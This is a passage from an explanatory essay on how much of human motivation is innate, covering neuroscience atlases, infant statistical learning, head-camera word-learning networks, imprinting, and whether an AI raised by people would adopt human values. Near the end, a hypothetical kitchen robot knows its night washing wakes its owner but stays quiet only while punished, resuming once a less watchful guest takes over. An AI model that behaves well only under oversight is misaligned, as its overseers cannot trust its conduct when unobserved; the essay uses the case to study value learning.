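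The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, also takes the cell types as support for Byrnes's theory. He reasons that a learner needs only a generic scaffold and a learning rule, while a built-in teacher needs a lot of information about what its species will have to learn. In 2016 he had proposed that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals. But these three judgments aren't independent, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing, and Marblestone for conversations. The interpretation of the atlases therefore depends on Byrnes's theory, although the underlying measurements don't.

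The variety of cell types in the deep regions is good evidence that genes put a lot of specific design there, but it doesn't show what the design is for. Chen and Macosko mention that swallowing requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while it monitors breathing and the contents of the mouth. A brainstem full of circuits like that would have many cell types even if the reward function were short. The uniformity of the cortex also doesn't prove that it starts out empty. A memory chip consists of millions of nearly identical cells whether it is blank or holds a program, and genes could likewise store innate content in the connections among cells of a few types. The number of types also depends on how finely biologists divide the groups, and these counts come from mice.

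Stimulating the brain gives more direct evidence about motivation. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. They also cite reports that electrical stimulation in people brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity. In one of these cases, from 1999, a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease became deeply depressed within seconds when doctors turned on an electrode in her midbrain. She recovered less than 90 seconds after they turned it off. Such results can show that stimulating a region sets off an emotion, but not that the region contains everything the emotion needs, because the signals spread to the rest of the brain.

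### How can genes attach a drive to a learned concept?

People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, even though the hypothalamus doesn't represent scientists. If the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent scientists, friends, or debt.

In *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner concluded that genes mostly don't make such connections directly. He compared the problem to writing a program, before an AI is trained, that will find the AI's concept of a tree and use it to count trees. We wouldn't know where in the AI to look. For the same reason, he doubted that genes could specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, cheating on a partner or a person of higher status. Genes can use information from the senses because it arrives in predictable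 places, so they could easily specify a circuit that rewards a person for seeing a cute face.

Turner argued that even if most people's concept of a person forms in roughly the same place in the brain, as the response to written words does, an innate circuit that checked that place would not explain why people blind from birth care about others. Their brains are organised very differently, so the circuit would check the wrong place. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%. He raised it to about 8% after a conversation with another researcher, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s critique in which Daniel Lehrman traced the supposedly innate pecking of chicks to movements they had made inside the egg.

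Cannell thinks evolution got around the problem through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. Genes build a crude detector for something, and the brain then finds the learned concept whose activity best matches the detector's.

Suppose an engineer wants the kitchen robot to be drawn to its owner but can't predict which unit in its network will come to represent the owner. The engineer installs a detector that fires when something tall and warm moves nearby. It fires in 20 of the first 100 minutes, and the robot compares it with what its network has learned to recognise:

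| Learned unit | Detector fires while the unit is active | Detector fires while the unit is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Owner nearby | 18 of 20 minutes (90%) | 2 of 80 minutes (2.5%) |
| Daylight | 12 of 50 minutes (24%) | 8 of 50 minutes (16%) |
| Refrigerator humming | 8 of 40 minutes (20%) | 12 of 60 minutes (20%) |

A rule that attaches the drive to the best-matching unit will select the one for the owner, wherever it is in the network. The robot can then respond when it hears the owner's voice from the hall, which the detector can't do. But if a builder spends those first minutes in the kitchen while the owner is away, the drive will attach to the unit for the builder.

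According to a reply to Turner's essay, a newly hatched chick seems to start with a detector for something like a large moving object that stays nearby. This is nearly always a parent, but imprinting can go wrong, and the chick may imprint on a person or a glider instead. The same reply tries to explain jealousy in two steps. Attraction first attaches to a particular person, and then simple cues such as smiles, gaze and touch help the brain find the concept of that person being attracted to someone else.

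Turner accepted imprinting but didn't think it refuted him, since a chick can see its parent. He couldn't think of a detector simple enough for genes to build but accurate enough to recognize being cheated. So both men believe that genes can attach drives to concepts that have some reliable sensory sign. They disagree about how far a chain of such signs could reach into abstract thought. Another commenter suggested that the body could be an intermediate link. Imagining a dangerous person with a weapon produces physical fear, and a brain that learns to predict its own bodily states will already have connected the thought to the fear. Turner asked for evidence that this gives genes access to abstract concepts, and didn't get much of an answer.

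In a related proposal, which Marblestone explains in Asterisk, Byrnes suggests that certain circuits in the Learning Subsystem learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. He calls these circuits Thought Assessors. One might predict goosebumps, another flight and another crying. Each receives input from many learned concepts, keeps the inputs that improve its prediction and weakens the others. The kitchen robot's value function works in much the same way but predicts only reward, whereas Byrnes thinks people may have hundreds or thousands of assessors.

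Laughter is his most developed example. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. An assessor learns which situations lead to laughter. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the response can spread to jokes and awkward moments, although no gene specifies either.

Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, but some of what it requires occurs in animals. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times, and some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from the memorised song. So a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, as one would expect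 if several assessors were learning different things.

### How complicated are human drives?

Cannell and Byrnes agree on much of this machinery but disagree about how many drives use it. They argued at length about landscape preferences. Some evolutionary psychologists think people are born with a taste for the kind of place where their ancestors lived. In 1982 the psychologists John Balling and John Falk showed Americans of various ages pictures of savanna, desert and three kinds of forest. Eight-year-olds liked savanna best, although none had been to one, while older people liked familiar landscapes about as much as savanna. A later survey of favorite paintings found that people in many countries like water, trees and animals, but they may have learned these preferences from calendars.

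Byrnes thinks animals probably have an innate preference for certain habitats, because an animal can't easily learn where to live by trial and error if its first mistake may kill it. A simple calculation on what the animal sees could steer it toward better places. He thinks the brainstem responds to some much cruder feature rather than recognising trees or water, so an abstract painting might trigger the same response.

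Cannell thinks a drive for information explains nearly all of this. He says people like views that offer something to learn or explore, and a path that curves out of sight offers both. Byrnes asked about someone who has looked at the same river from the same window for three years and never seen a boat or an animal on it. He thought the view no longer offered any useful information. Cannell replied that the light and weather keep changing, and that a river suggests a landscape to explore.

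Neither theory makes a sharp prediction here, because Byrnes can't say which feature the brainstem responds to and Cannell can find some information in almost any view. The results for eight-year-olds fit Byrnes's theory slightly better, but children that age could already have seen savannas in picture books.

They also differ over social instincts. Byrnes guesses that Cannell would expect about five separate innate reactions, while he himself would expect about 30. But when Byrnes suggested that a full description of the human reward function would take something like thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), Cannell said that sounded reasonable. If the description had 5,000 lines of 40 characters each, it would come to 200,000 bits at James's rate of one bit per character. That is about 200 times James's kilobit, but only about 0.003% of the genome.

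So Cannell came to accept a reward function far longer than a single drive to survive. But those thousands of lines describe a human being. Byrnes thinks general intelligence could need few enough of them that a competent researcher would get them right after a couple of tries, though he allows that this might be extremely hard.

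## How much of infant learning happens without reward?

A reward function could take thousands of lines to describe and still contribute very little to what an infant learns. In 2010, Cannell thought most infant learning was unsupervised and had little or nothing to do with a value system. To check this claim, we have to decide how to measure "most", and different measures give very different answers.

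### Three meanings of "most"

Suppose the kitchen robot's camera supplies a million bits of information a minute and its reward supplies one bit, which is 1 if its owner is in the room and 0 otherwise. The robot learns to follow its owner and spends 50 minutes of every hour in the same room as its owner, whereas without the reward it would wander and spend only 10. After a month it can recognise 100 kinds of object. An identical robot with no reward can recognise only 70, because it has seen fewer objects in use.

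| What we measure | Calculation | Reward's share |
|---|---|---|
| Information received | 1 bit out of about 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Learning lost without the reward | 30 objects out of 100 | 30% |
| Experience the reward selected | 40 minutes out of 60 | 67% |

So reward can seem negligible or dominant in the same robot, depending on the measure.

Each measure can also mislead. The amounts of learning lost by removing different parts can add up to more than 100%. Removing the robot's camera loses all of the learning, because the robot then recognises nothing, but removing the reward still loses 30%. Showing that an infant's senses matter a great deal therefore doesn't show that its drives matter little. The share of experience selected by the reward can overstate how much the reward contributes to learning, because the robot might have learned just as much in the empty rooms.

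### LeCun's cake

Researchers who say infants learn mostly without reward are often thinking of the amount of information. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake at NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". Supervised learning, which uses labels that people provide, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

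LeCun compares types of learning by how much a machine has to predict from each example. His slides for a talk put reinforcement learning at "a few bits for some samples" and supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample (LeCun, 2022). Synced (2019) reports his figure for unsupervised learning as millions of bits, and adds that he thinks a machine can be larger if it has more to predict. As a crude illustration, a network with a billion adjustable numbers would need a billion one-bit rewards to get one bit of guidance per number, but only a thousand video clips with a million bits each.

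We can make a similar estimate for an infant, though the inputs are guesses. Suppose the infant's vision carries about as much information as a modest-quality compressed video, and a reward signal has about 1,000 distinguishable levels and changes every second.

| Source | Bits per second | Bits in a 10-hour waking day |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1,000,000 | 36 billion |
| One reward signal | 10 | 360,000 |
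| 500 such signals | 5,000 | 180 million |

A single reward signal would supply about 0.001% of the information. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds of training signals, but even 500 of them would supply about 0.5%. These guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and most of the information would still come from the senses.

A small signal can still have a large effect. Choosing one of 1,024 films takes only 10 bits, but it determines which 7.2 billion bits a viewer receives over two hours at the rate above. An infant who turns toward a voice instead of a wall makes the same kind of choice. Reversing the sign of the kitchen robot's reward for clean plates changes only one bit, but it would make the robot avoid clean plates.

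LeCun also gives drives a role. His 2022 slides say that babies learn how the world works "largely by observation, with remarkably little interaction (initially)", but that claim is about the world model. In a later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he described human and animal behavior as "driven by objectives (drives)", and his proposed architecture has a fixed intrinsic cost. His cake analogy therefore supports Cannell's view of where an infant's knowledge comes from, but doesn't show that the infant could do without a value system.

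### Two minutes of nonsense speech

The best-known evidence that infants learn without reward comes from an experiment on how they find words in speech. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant who hears "prettybaby" has to work out that "pretty" and "baby" are separate words. One clue is that syllables within a word follow each other more regularly than syllables on either side of a boundary. The transition probability measures this regularity:

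transition probability from X to Y = times Y comes right after X / times X occurs

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether infants could use this clue alone. They made up four three-syllable words, such as "golabu" and "padoti", and played them 45 times each in random order, in a monotone with no pauses. "La" always followed "go", so the transition probability was 1. Any of the other three words could follow "golabu", so "pa" followed "bu" only about 15 times, a transition probability of about 1/3.

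After two minutes, the infants listened for different lengths of time to the made-up words and to sequences that crossed a word boundary, such as "bupado", so they could tell the two apart. In this example, though, "golabu" also occurs three times as often as "bupado", and the infants might have noticed only which sequences were more common. A follow-up by the same group, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants do use transition probabilities. *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) adds that learners can also use frequency.

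Psychologists call this statistical learning. In his primer *Statistical learning*, Aslin (2017) says the original experiment involved "no instruction, reinforcement, or feedback", and that dozens of others have confirmed the effect with different senses, materials and species. Infants seem to learn much of their first language in a similar way. Aslin and Saffran point out that parents rarely correct their children's grammar, and that by 12 months infants have learned, just by listening, which speech sounds their language distinguishes.

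However, the results from eight-month-olds don't rule out a role for innate drives. The infants were awake and interested enough to listen, and the test worked only because they found one kind of sequence more interesting than the other. Brain recordings from newborns avoid much of this problem.

In *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 67 babies between one and four days old as they heard four syllables a second. When the syllables came in random order, the babies' brain activity showed a matching rhythm of four beats a second. Then the researchers arranged the syllables into two-syllable words. Within two minutes, a second rhythm appeared at two beats a second, the rate of the words. A baby who noticed only single syllables would not be expected to produce this second rhythm.

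The experiment also shows how much the learning depends on the way the brain divides up sound. Six voices spoke the six syllables, making 36 different sounds, and the voice changed at random from one syllable to the next. A learner that treated each combination as a separate sound would have to track 36 × 36 = 1,296 transitions. The transition probabilities would be only 1/6 within words and 1/12 between them, and the researchers expected newborns to fail. But if the brain tracks syllables and voices separately, it needs only two tables of 36 transitions each, and the syllable probabilities are 1 within words and 1/2 between them. The newborns succeeded, and so did a second group who heard regular patterns of voices with random syllables.

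This supports Aslin and Saffran's argument that statistical learning needs built-in limits. A learner could compute endless statistics. With just 12 syllables, there are 144 possible pairs of neighbors, 1,728 possible groups of three, and another 144 possible pairs with one syllable between them. A newborn's brain must already favor some of these over others. This preference is part of the learning substrate rather than a drive, because it doesn't make any outcome rewarding.

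An earlier experiment came even closer to learning without motivation, because the babies were asleep. In *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) found that newborns' brain activity began to follow the rhythm of the words within two minutes. Afterward, their brain responses depended on whether a sequence began with the right syllable, but not on whether the rest was correct. So a baby can pick up some structure while asleep, but may remember little of it.

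Results from older infants are less consistent when researchers rely on behavior. Capparini, Fourdin and colleagues (2026), in *Untangling brain and behavioural measures of visual statistical learning*, warn that tests given after infants have heard or seen a pattern "can yield variable outcomes". However, *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, which combined 63 experiments with 1,318 infants, found strong evidence for a related skill, learning patterns of repetition, such as one syllable followed by another that repeats. It also found that publication bias doesn't explain the most important results. The evidence was strongest when the sounds or pictures were meaningful to infants or could communicate something. Nobody rewarded the infants for learning, but they may have paid more attention to such material.

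### Learning words from one child's recordings

Two minutes of nonsense syllables differ greatly from what a child hears and sees in a year. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks on recordings from SAYCam, a project in which three children wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from one of these children, or about 1% of the child's waking hours over a year and a half. They extracted 600,000 images and 37,500 utterances that people had spoken to the child. One network turned each image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the lists more similar for an image and an utterance from the same moment, and less similar for other pairs. A common form of the loss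 for an image is:

loss = −ln [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …) ]

Here s₁ is the similarity between the image and its own utterance, s₂ and so on are its similarities to other utterances, and τ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose τ is 0.07 and a picture of a ball has a similarity of 0.50 to its own utterance, "throw the ball", and 0.36 to the only other utterance, "time for lunch". The fraction in brackets is then 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.69. Reducing the loss gradually links "ball" to pictures of balls, without anyone rewarding the network for a right answer.

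To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four images, and it chose the image most similar to the word. One test used 22 words and images from the child's own recordings. The other used 64 kinds of object on plain white backgrounds.

| Network | Child's own recordings | Objects on white backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same recordings, with the utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
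| Same recordings, but the image network never learned | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images and captions from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The network did nearly as well as CLIP on familiar scenes, despite having little data. It did much worse on new pictures, but still scored above chance on 58 of the 64 objects. It mistakenly associated the word "hand" with sand because the adults mostly said it while the child was playing with sand.

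The shuffled version received the same images and utterances, and so almost the same amount of information, but it learned almost nothing about which words went with which objects, because the useful information was in which images and utterances occurred together. Measuring learning in bits can therefore be misleading. Examples also vary in usefulness. Vong and colleagues estimate that one direct label was at least as useful as seven examples from ordinary speech.

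Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment for all three children, using software to transcribe the speech. On a test of 41 words, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%, so the first child wasn't a special case. A network trained on about 3.5 times as much data from the first child scored 63.2% on the 22 words, only a little better than the original network.

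A built-in bias can also help. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) note in *Objects Before Words* that adults often name things that are out of view or hard to pick out in a cluttered scene. They gave a network a bias toward dividing each scene into objects, and it scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 network on a version of the first test with 15 words. Like the newborns' separate treatment of syllables and voices, this bias affects how the learner processes its input and doesn't make the learner want anything.

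Unlike children, all these networks learned from still images and written transcripts, so they got no information from tone of voice, and they went through the same recordings many times. They also learned only which words go with which pictures, which is a small part of knowing a language. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which compares models trained on a larger collection of infant video, says questions remain about how robust and general such learning is.

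### Objects without labels or rewards

Infants learn about objects before they learn what most of them are called. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, roughly three months of waking experience. The network's only task was to fill in missing parts of images.

The researchers divided each training image into 1,024 squares. The network received one complete image and about 100 squares of another taken a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the second image. The first image showed what a cup looked like, and the network had to use the few visible squares of the second to infer how the cup or the camera had moved.

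Once the network was trained, the researchers could use its predictions to find objects. They shifted one square on a cup slightly and checked what else the network predicted would move. If it predicted that the handle and rim would move but the table wouldn't, they treated the moving parts as one object. The network separated objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of labelled images, though not as well as the best one. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, it was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It also scored close to 100% in almost every category of a short physics test, which included predicting what happens when a hand pulls away an object that is supporting another.

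A network trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. It did similarly well when it saw the recordings only once, in the order the child experienced them. But performance fell substantially when the researchers hid equal parts of both images instead of nearly all of the second. A general instruction to predict wasn't enough, because performance also depended on what the network had to predict.

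These results count against the idea that a learner needs Edelman's kind of value signal to sort the world into objects. But the network had built-in structure. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could supply an architecture, a learning rule and short programs for extracting properties such as depth and motion, while experience supplies the content. Their model doesn't cover named categories, and they didn't test whether it represents hidden objects as still existing. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that video may not be enough for learning everyday physics.

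Brain scans provide some evidence about whether infants learn about objects this way too. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports usable scans from 101 of 130 two-month-olds, who were awake and looking at pictures from 12 categories. Pictures from the same category already produced similar patterns of activity in a part of the cortex that adults use to recognize objects. The patterns also differed between animate and inanimate things, even after the researchers allowed for differences in size, shape and color. The correlation between the patterns and this distinction was about 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In tests of where infants look, the distinction doesn't show until about 10 months.

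Two-month-olds can't crawl to objects or pick them up, so they have had little chance to learn these categories from rewards for handling things. It is less clear that they learned the categories at all. O'Doherty and colleagues found that the infants' brain patterns resembled those in an artificial network trained on images, which shows that experience could have produced them. But some of the organisation might be genetic, and Nature Asia (2026) says the findings raise the question of how much was present from birth. The scans are therefore stronger evidence that infants can have categories without reward than that they learn them without it.

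### Who pointed the camera?

A network trained on recordings from a camera worn by a child has no drives of its own, but the child's drives influenced what the camera recorded. When the child turned to look at a cat or crawled over to a ball, the camera moved too. The adults then talked about the cat or the ball, partly because the child was interested in it. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their network's success depended in part on "the child's actions, attention, and social engagement".

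One could test how much these choices matter by fixing a second camera to a robot vacuum cleaner in the same house and training a network on its recordings. The camera would film the same rooms and pick up many of the same conversations, but the vacuum cleaner's route would determine its view. If that network learned as many words, the child's choices would matter little for this kind of learning.

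Differences between the SAYCam children offer a rough substitute. The network for child A scored 43%, while the one for child Y scored 49%. The two had similar amounts of video, 141 and 137 hours according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. Vong and Lake watched some of the recordings and noticed that A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. If that explains the whole difference, it reduced what A's network learned by about a quarter, since A's network scored 18 points above chance and Y's scored 24. Three children are too few to be sure, and the recordings reflect the parents' interests as well as the child's.

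What infants see also changes as they grow. *EgoBabyVLM* describes an earlier collection of 143 hours of head-camera video in which faces became less common and hands more common as the infants got older. Their drives can't fully explain this change, because a young baby spends a lot of time in someone's arms and an older one can sit up and reach for things. But a baby with no interest in people or objects would presumably see less of both.

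Several experiments suggest that infants have built-in preferences about where to look. Mark Johnson and his colleagues reported in 1991 that newborns follow face-like patterns. Celeste Kidd and her colleagues reported in 2012 that infants pay most attention to events that are neither very predictable nor very surprising. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that infants explore an object more after it has seemed to do something impossible.

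These findings about attention and exploration don't establish that the infants received a reward. A newborn could follow a face by reflex. The preference for moderate surprise looks very much like Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress, but a rule that simply held the eyes on such events would produce the same behavior. Exploring a surprising object gives an infant better information about it, whatever the motive. To show that a sight is rewarding, an experimenter would have to find that infants learn a new action, such as kicking a switch, to see it again.

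A preference can have a large effect on what an infant learns even if it isn't a reward. Suppose a baby is awake for eight hours a day and would see faces 10% of the time by chance, but a built-in preference raises this to 25%. After 60 days, the baby has seen 72 extra hours of faces, which is more than all the recordings from which the 2024 network learned its words. The preference only needs to make the baby look at faces, because the baby can then learn about them through ordinary unsupervised learning.

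Aslin and Saffran say that statistical learning can occur without conscious attention, but that attention clearly speeds it up. The newborns who learned in their sleep fit this account, since they picked up the pattern but seem to have retained only part of it. Even O'Doherty and colleagues had to hold the infants' interest to get their scans, so they made the pictures grow larger on the screen.

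### When someone answers

In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu reported that infants learned Mandarin sounds from live speakers but not from recordings. The infants may have enjoyed the company, which would be a reward. They may also have paid closer attention to a person than to a screen or loudspeaker. Or a live speaker may give better information, for example by looking at a toy while naming it or by waiting until the infant is ready to listen. The comparison between live and recorded speech doesn't separate these explanations.

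Infants might learn a simple pattern from sound alone but need a person's help with a complicated one. This could explain why two minutes of recorded nonsense taught infants to find words, while recordings failed to teach Mandarin. The nonsense language had only 12 syllables, which always came in the same four words, and real speech is far less regular.

Babbling provides better evidence for reward. Michael Goldstein and his colleagues reported in 2003 that a parent's responses shape an infant's babbling, and Aslin and Saffran accept that such responses can make infants' sounds more like their parents' speech. A smile or a touch right after a sound could well reinforce it, as food reinforces pressing a lever. But if the infant's sounds come to resemble what the parent says, the infant must also be learning from the content of the parent's speech. A smile can encourage a baby to babble more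 without giving the baby any information about how an English vowel sounds. Reward and unsupervised learning probably work together here, with reward affecting what the infant does and the parent's speech providing a model to copy.

Children don't always need anyone to respond to them to learn words. Vong and Lake cite experiments in which children learned new words by overhearing other people, although the words often had to be relevant to something the children could see. This suggests that better information can sometimes replace social reward. It would also explain why a conversation between A's parents about something out of view helped the network so little.

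### Which claim survives?

Cannell's claim that infants learn mostly without supervision is very probably true if "mostly" refers to the amount of information. Even with generous assumptions about how much information reward signals carry, the senses supply hundreds of times as much. Infants can also find structure in that sensory information when nobody rewards them, and artificial networks can learn a good deal about words and objects from the same kind of experience.

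Nobody knows how much less an infant would learn without its drives, because it would be unethical to raise one without them. Sleeping newborns learned something over two minutes, children who can't feel pain still learn to talk, and mice without dopamine learned where their food was. But each of these cases removes a single drive or covers a short period. An infant with no curiosity, hunger or interest in other people might learn far less over a year than these cases suggest.

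Babies look at faces, explore surprising objects and get adults to talk about whatever interests them. Nobody has measured how much of an infant's experience its drives and built-in preferences select in these ways, but the share is unlikely to be negligible, which counts against Cannell. His claim that infant learning has little or nothing to do with a value system doesn't follow from the fact that it is mostly unsupervised. He could accept some of this, because the drive to learn that he wanted to keep works largely by selecting experience.

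For an engineer, the difference depends on where the data comes from. A network trained on recordings of a child's experience can benefit from the child's curiosity without being curious itself, but a robot that has to collect its own experience needs something to make it seek out things it can learn from.

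## Would a learner with few drives take on the values it is taught?

A robot that seeks out things to learn from would eventually learn a lot about what people consider right and wrong. Cannell expected an AI raised by people to pick up human morality this way, as he thought children do.

Cannell regarded morality as cultural knowledge that parents pass on much as they do language, and his main evidence was how widely it varies. The Aztecs believed that human sacrifice was noble, while many of the Spaniards who conquered them believed just as sincerely that the conquest was righteous. Cannell saw nothing in the genome that could explain such a difference. He thought children absorb their morality from thousands of small cues, such as a parent's tone of voice, the words "yes" and "no", and punishment. When James asked why an AI would return kindness with kindness, Cannell answered that it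 would if you raised it that way. He added that programmers couldn't code this in directly, because recognizing kindness depends on a huge number of other concepts that a learner gets only from experience.

James accepted that children learn most of the content of their values, but he asked why an AI would find "Because that hurts me" a valid point. He thought moral lessons have evolved to appeal to the particular drives that children have. A mind with other drives might still adopt human values, but its teachers would have to adapt each lesson to those drives, which nobody has practice doing.

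*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains a similar reply. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather, but only because they already have the machinery to do so. On this account, the Soviet Union couldn't raise a selfless New Soviet Human because children had no comparable machinery for becoming that selfless. Ordinary kindness develops easily, even in fairly bad homes, because its components are on a "prespecified parts list" that children are born with.

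Cannell claimed that an AI could get an alien morality only by inventing one or learning it from aliens. That claim is in tension with his own post, where he warned that the space of possible future minds is vast and that people wrongly picture their descendants as similar to themselves.

### Knowing a value and holding it

Two robots can learn the same lesson equally well and respond to it differently. Suppose a kitchen robot rates the plan of washing up at 3 a.m. with this rule, and carries out the plan if the score is above zero:

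score = number of clean plates − w × probability of waking the owner

There are 10 dirty plates. At first the robot thinks it has a 40% chance of waking the owner, and after several lectures it correctly puts the chance at 95%. If w is 20, the score falls from 2 to −9 and the robot stops washing at night. If w is 0, the score stays at 10, however well the robot understands the lectures. Both robots know that the noise wakes the owner and can explain why this is inconsiderate, but only the first counts it as a reason not to wash at night.

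The difference can be hard to see from outside. If the owner unplugs the second robot for a week whenever it wakes him, it will learn to be quiet at night, because it can't wash plates while it's unplugged. But if a guest took over the house and didn't know where the plug was, the robot would start washing at 3 a.m. again. Byrnes makes this distinction in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, where he says that acting ethically to win allies doesn't count as wanting to act ethically. He imagines telling someone that they ought to put pebbles in their ears because their ears have no pebbles in them but should. This persuades nobody, because a chain of reasons has to end at something the listener already finds motivating. Byrnes thinks that for ethics the chain ends at social instincts such as sympathy and a sense of fairness.

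A learner can also acquire new motivations, so the difference between the two robots can change. The second robot might come to place some value on quietness after years of being unplugged for noise, much as the doorway gained value by leading to the charger. That value would fade with the guest in charge unless something else kept rewarding quietness. The upbringing argument therefore needs a mechanism that makes the learner care about a teacher's approval. Cannell proposed imprinting. James asked why he expected it to work and how short a description of it could be.

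### What a chick brings to imprinting

In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis hatched chicks in the dark, then showed some a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic hen. Given a choice soon afterward, the chicks tended to approach the object they had seen. But among chicks tested a day later, both groups had shifted toward the fowl, including the group that had only seen the box. Chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer the fowl, provided they had had some general stimulation, such as time in a running wheel. So the preference developed without any experience of hens.

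Johnson and Horn then cut up stuffed fowl and rearranged the parts. The chicks preferred an intact bird to a jumbled one, and their preference depended on a properly arranged head and neck. The species hardly mattered, since a stuffed duck or even a polecat attracted them about as much. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues found that chicks were similarly unselective about movement. Chicks with no visual experience preferred to approach dots that moved like a walking hen rather than dots that moved randomly, but dots that moved like a walking cat attracted them just as much. In 2010 Orsola Rosa-Salva, Lucia Regolin and Vallortigara reported that chicks that had never seen a face preferred a simple face-like pattern to the same elements in another arrangement.

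The learning happens in a different part of the brain from the preference. Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a small region of the chicks' forebrain before exposing them to either the red box or the fowl. The damage severely impaired learning about the box but had much less effect on chicks exposed to the fowl, presumably because those chicks could still rely on the built-in preference.

Seeing the object is also rewarding. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese showed in 1969 that newly hatched chicks and ducklings learn to step on a pedal to switch on a flashing light. We lack similar evidence that human infants will learn a new action to see most of the things they like to look at.

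Imprinting is therefore a drive with a learning process attached, so Cannell's bare essentials already included a small value system in James's sense. That system also seems simple to specify, because a detector that can't tell a hen from a polecat would take far less code than a full description of a hen. An engineer might build something comparable for an AI without much trouble.

Imprinting gives the chick only an attachment, though, which is well short of a morality. A chick that imprints on a red box will follow it, but imprinting gives the chick no way to learn what a parent approves of and no reason to care. A 1998 experiment by Keith Kendrick and his colleagues came closer to showing a value being transmitted. They had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn kids. As adults, the males strongly preferred to court females of their foster mother's species, even after three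 years of living only with their own species. The females' preferences were weaker and reversed within a year or two. Upbringing determined which females the males preferred, but it didn't create their drive to mate, and it's hard to see what the foster mothers could have taught an animal without that drive.

### Raising a wolf like a dog

If the upbringing argument is right, animals with similar learning ability should turn out alike when people raise them alike. Researchers in Budapest tested something close to this by hand-raising wolf pups as intensively as any pet dog. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and his colleagues taught wolves and dogs to get meat from a container, then secretly made the task impossible. The dogs soon looked back at the person standing behind them, while the wolves mostly kept struggling with the container. In 2005 József Topál and his colleagues reported that 16-week-old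 dogs treated their owner quite differently from a stranger, but wolves of the same age and upbringing did not.

In 2022, however, Christina Hansen Wheat and her colleagues tested hand-raised wolves at 23 weeks and found that they did prefer a familiar person to a stranger. Perhaps wolves become attached to people more slowly, or the individual animals differed. Still, the looking-back result fits James's view well. Dogs get help and instruction by glancing at a person's face, so an animal that doesn't glance will learn less from the same teacher. Wolves can learn from people when they pay attention, but they seem less inclined to do so.

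Children have a strong tendency to copy what they are shown. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some pointless steps, such as poking a stick into a hole in the top. When the box was transparent and the stick visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees usually skipped that step, but the children still copied it.

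Cannell could take this as evidence that children absorb culture without needing a reason. In a 2025 discussion, a commenter similarly suggested to Byrnes that children might absorb kindness from their surroundings as they absorb grammar, with no reward involved. Byrnes replied that people imitate because they want to. Someone who sees where you keep the apples will copy you because they already wanted an apple. A teenager whose admired classmates start skateboarding may suddenly want to skateboard, and Byrnes attributes this new desire to social instincts. He also pointed out that people in every culture have thought of being mean. They can choose to be mean or kind every time they meet someone, so they need a motive to be kind.

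Byrnes's second point is more convincing than his first. A machine can copy people without wanting to, like the robot that does whatever it predicts its owner would do. But a learner that has its own drives, and merely knows how people behave when they are kind, can compare kindness with the alternatives.

### People who know the rules

People with strong psychopathic traits are a more direct test because they grow up in human families, speak the language and hear the same lessons as everyone else. Researchers usually measure these traits with Robert Hare's checklist, which scores prisoners from 0 to 40 on items such as lack of remorse and impulsiveness.

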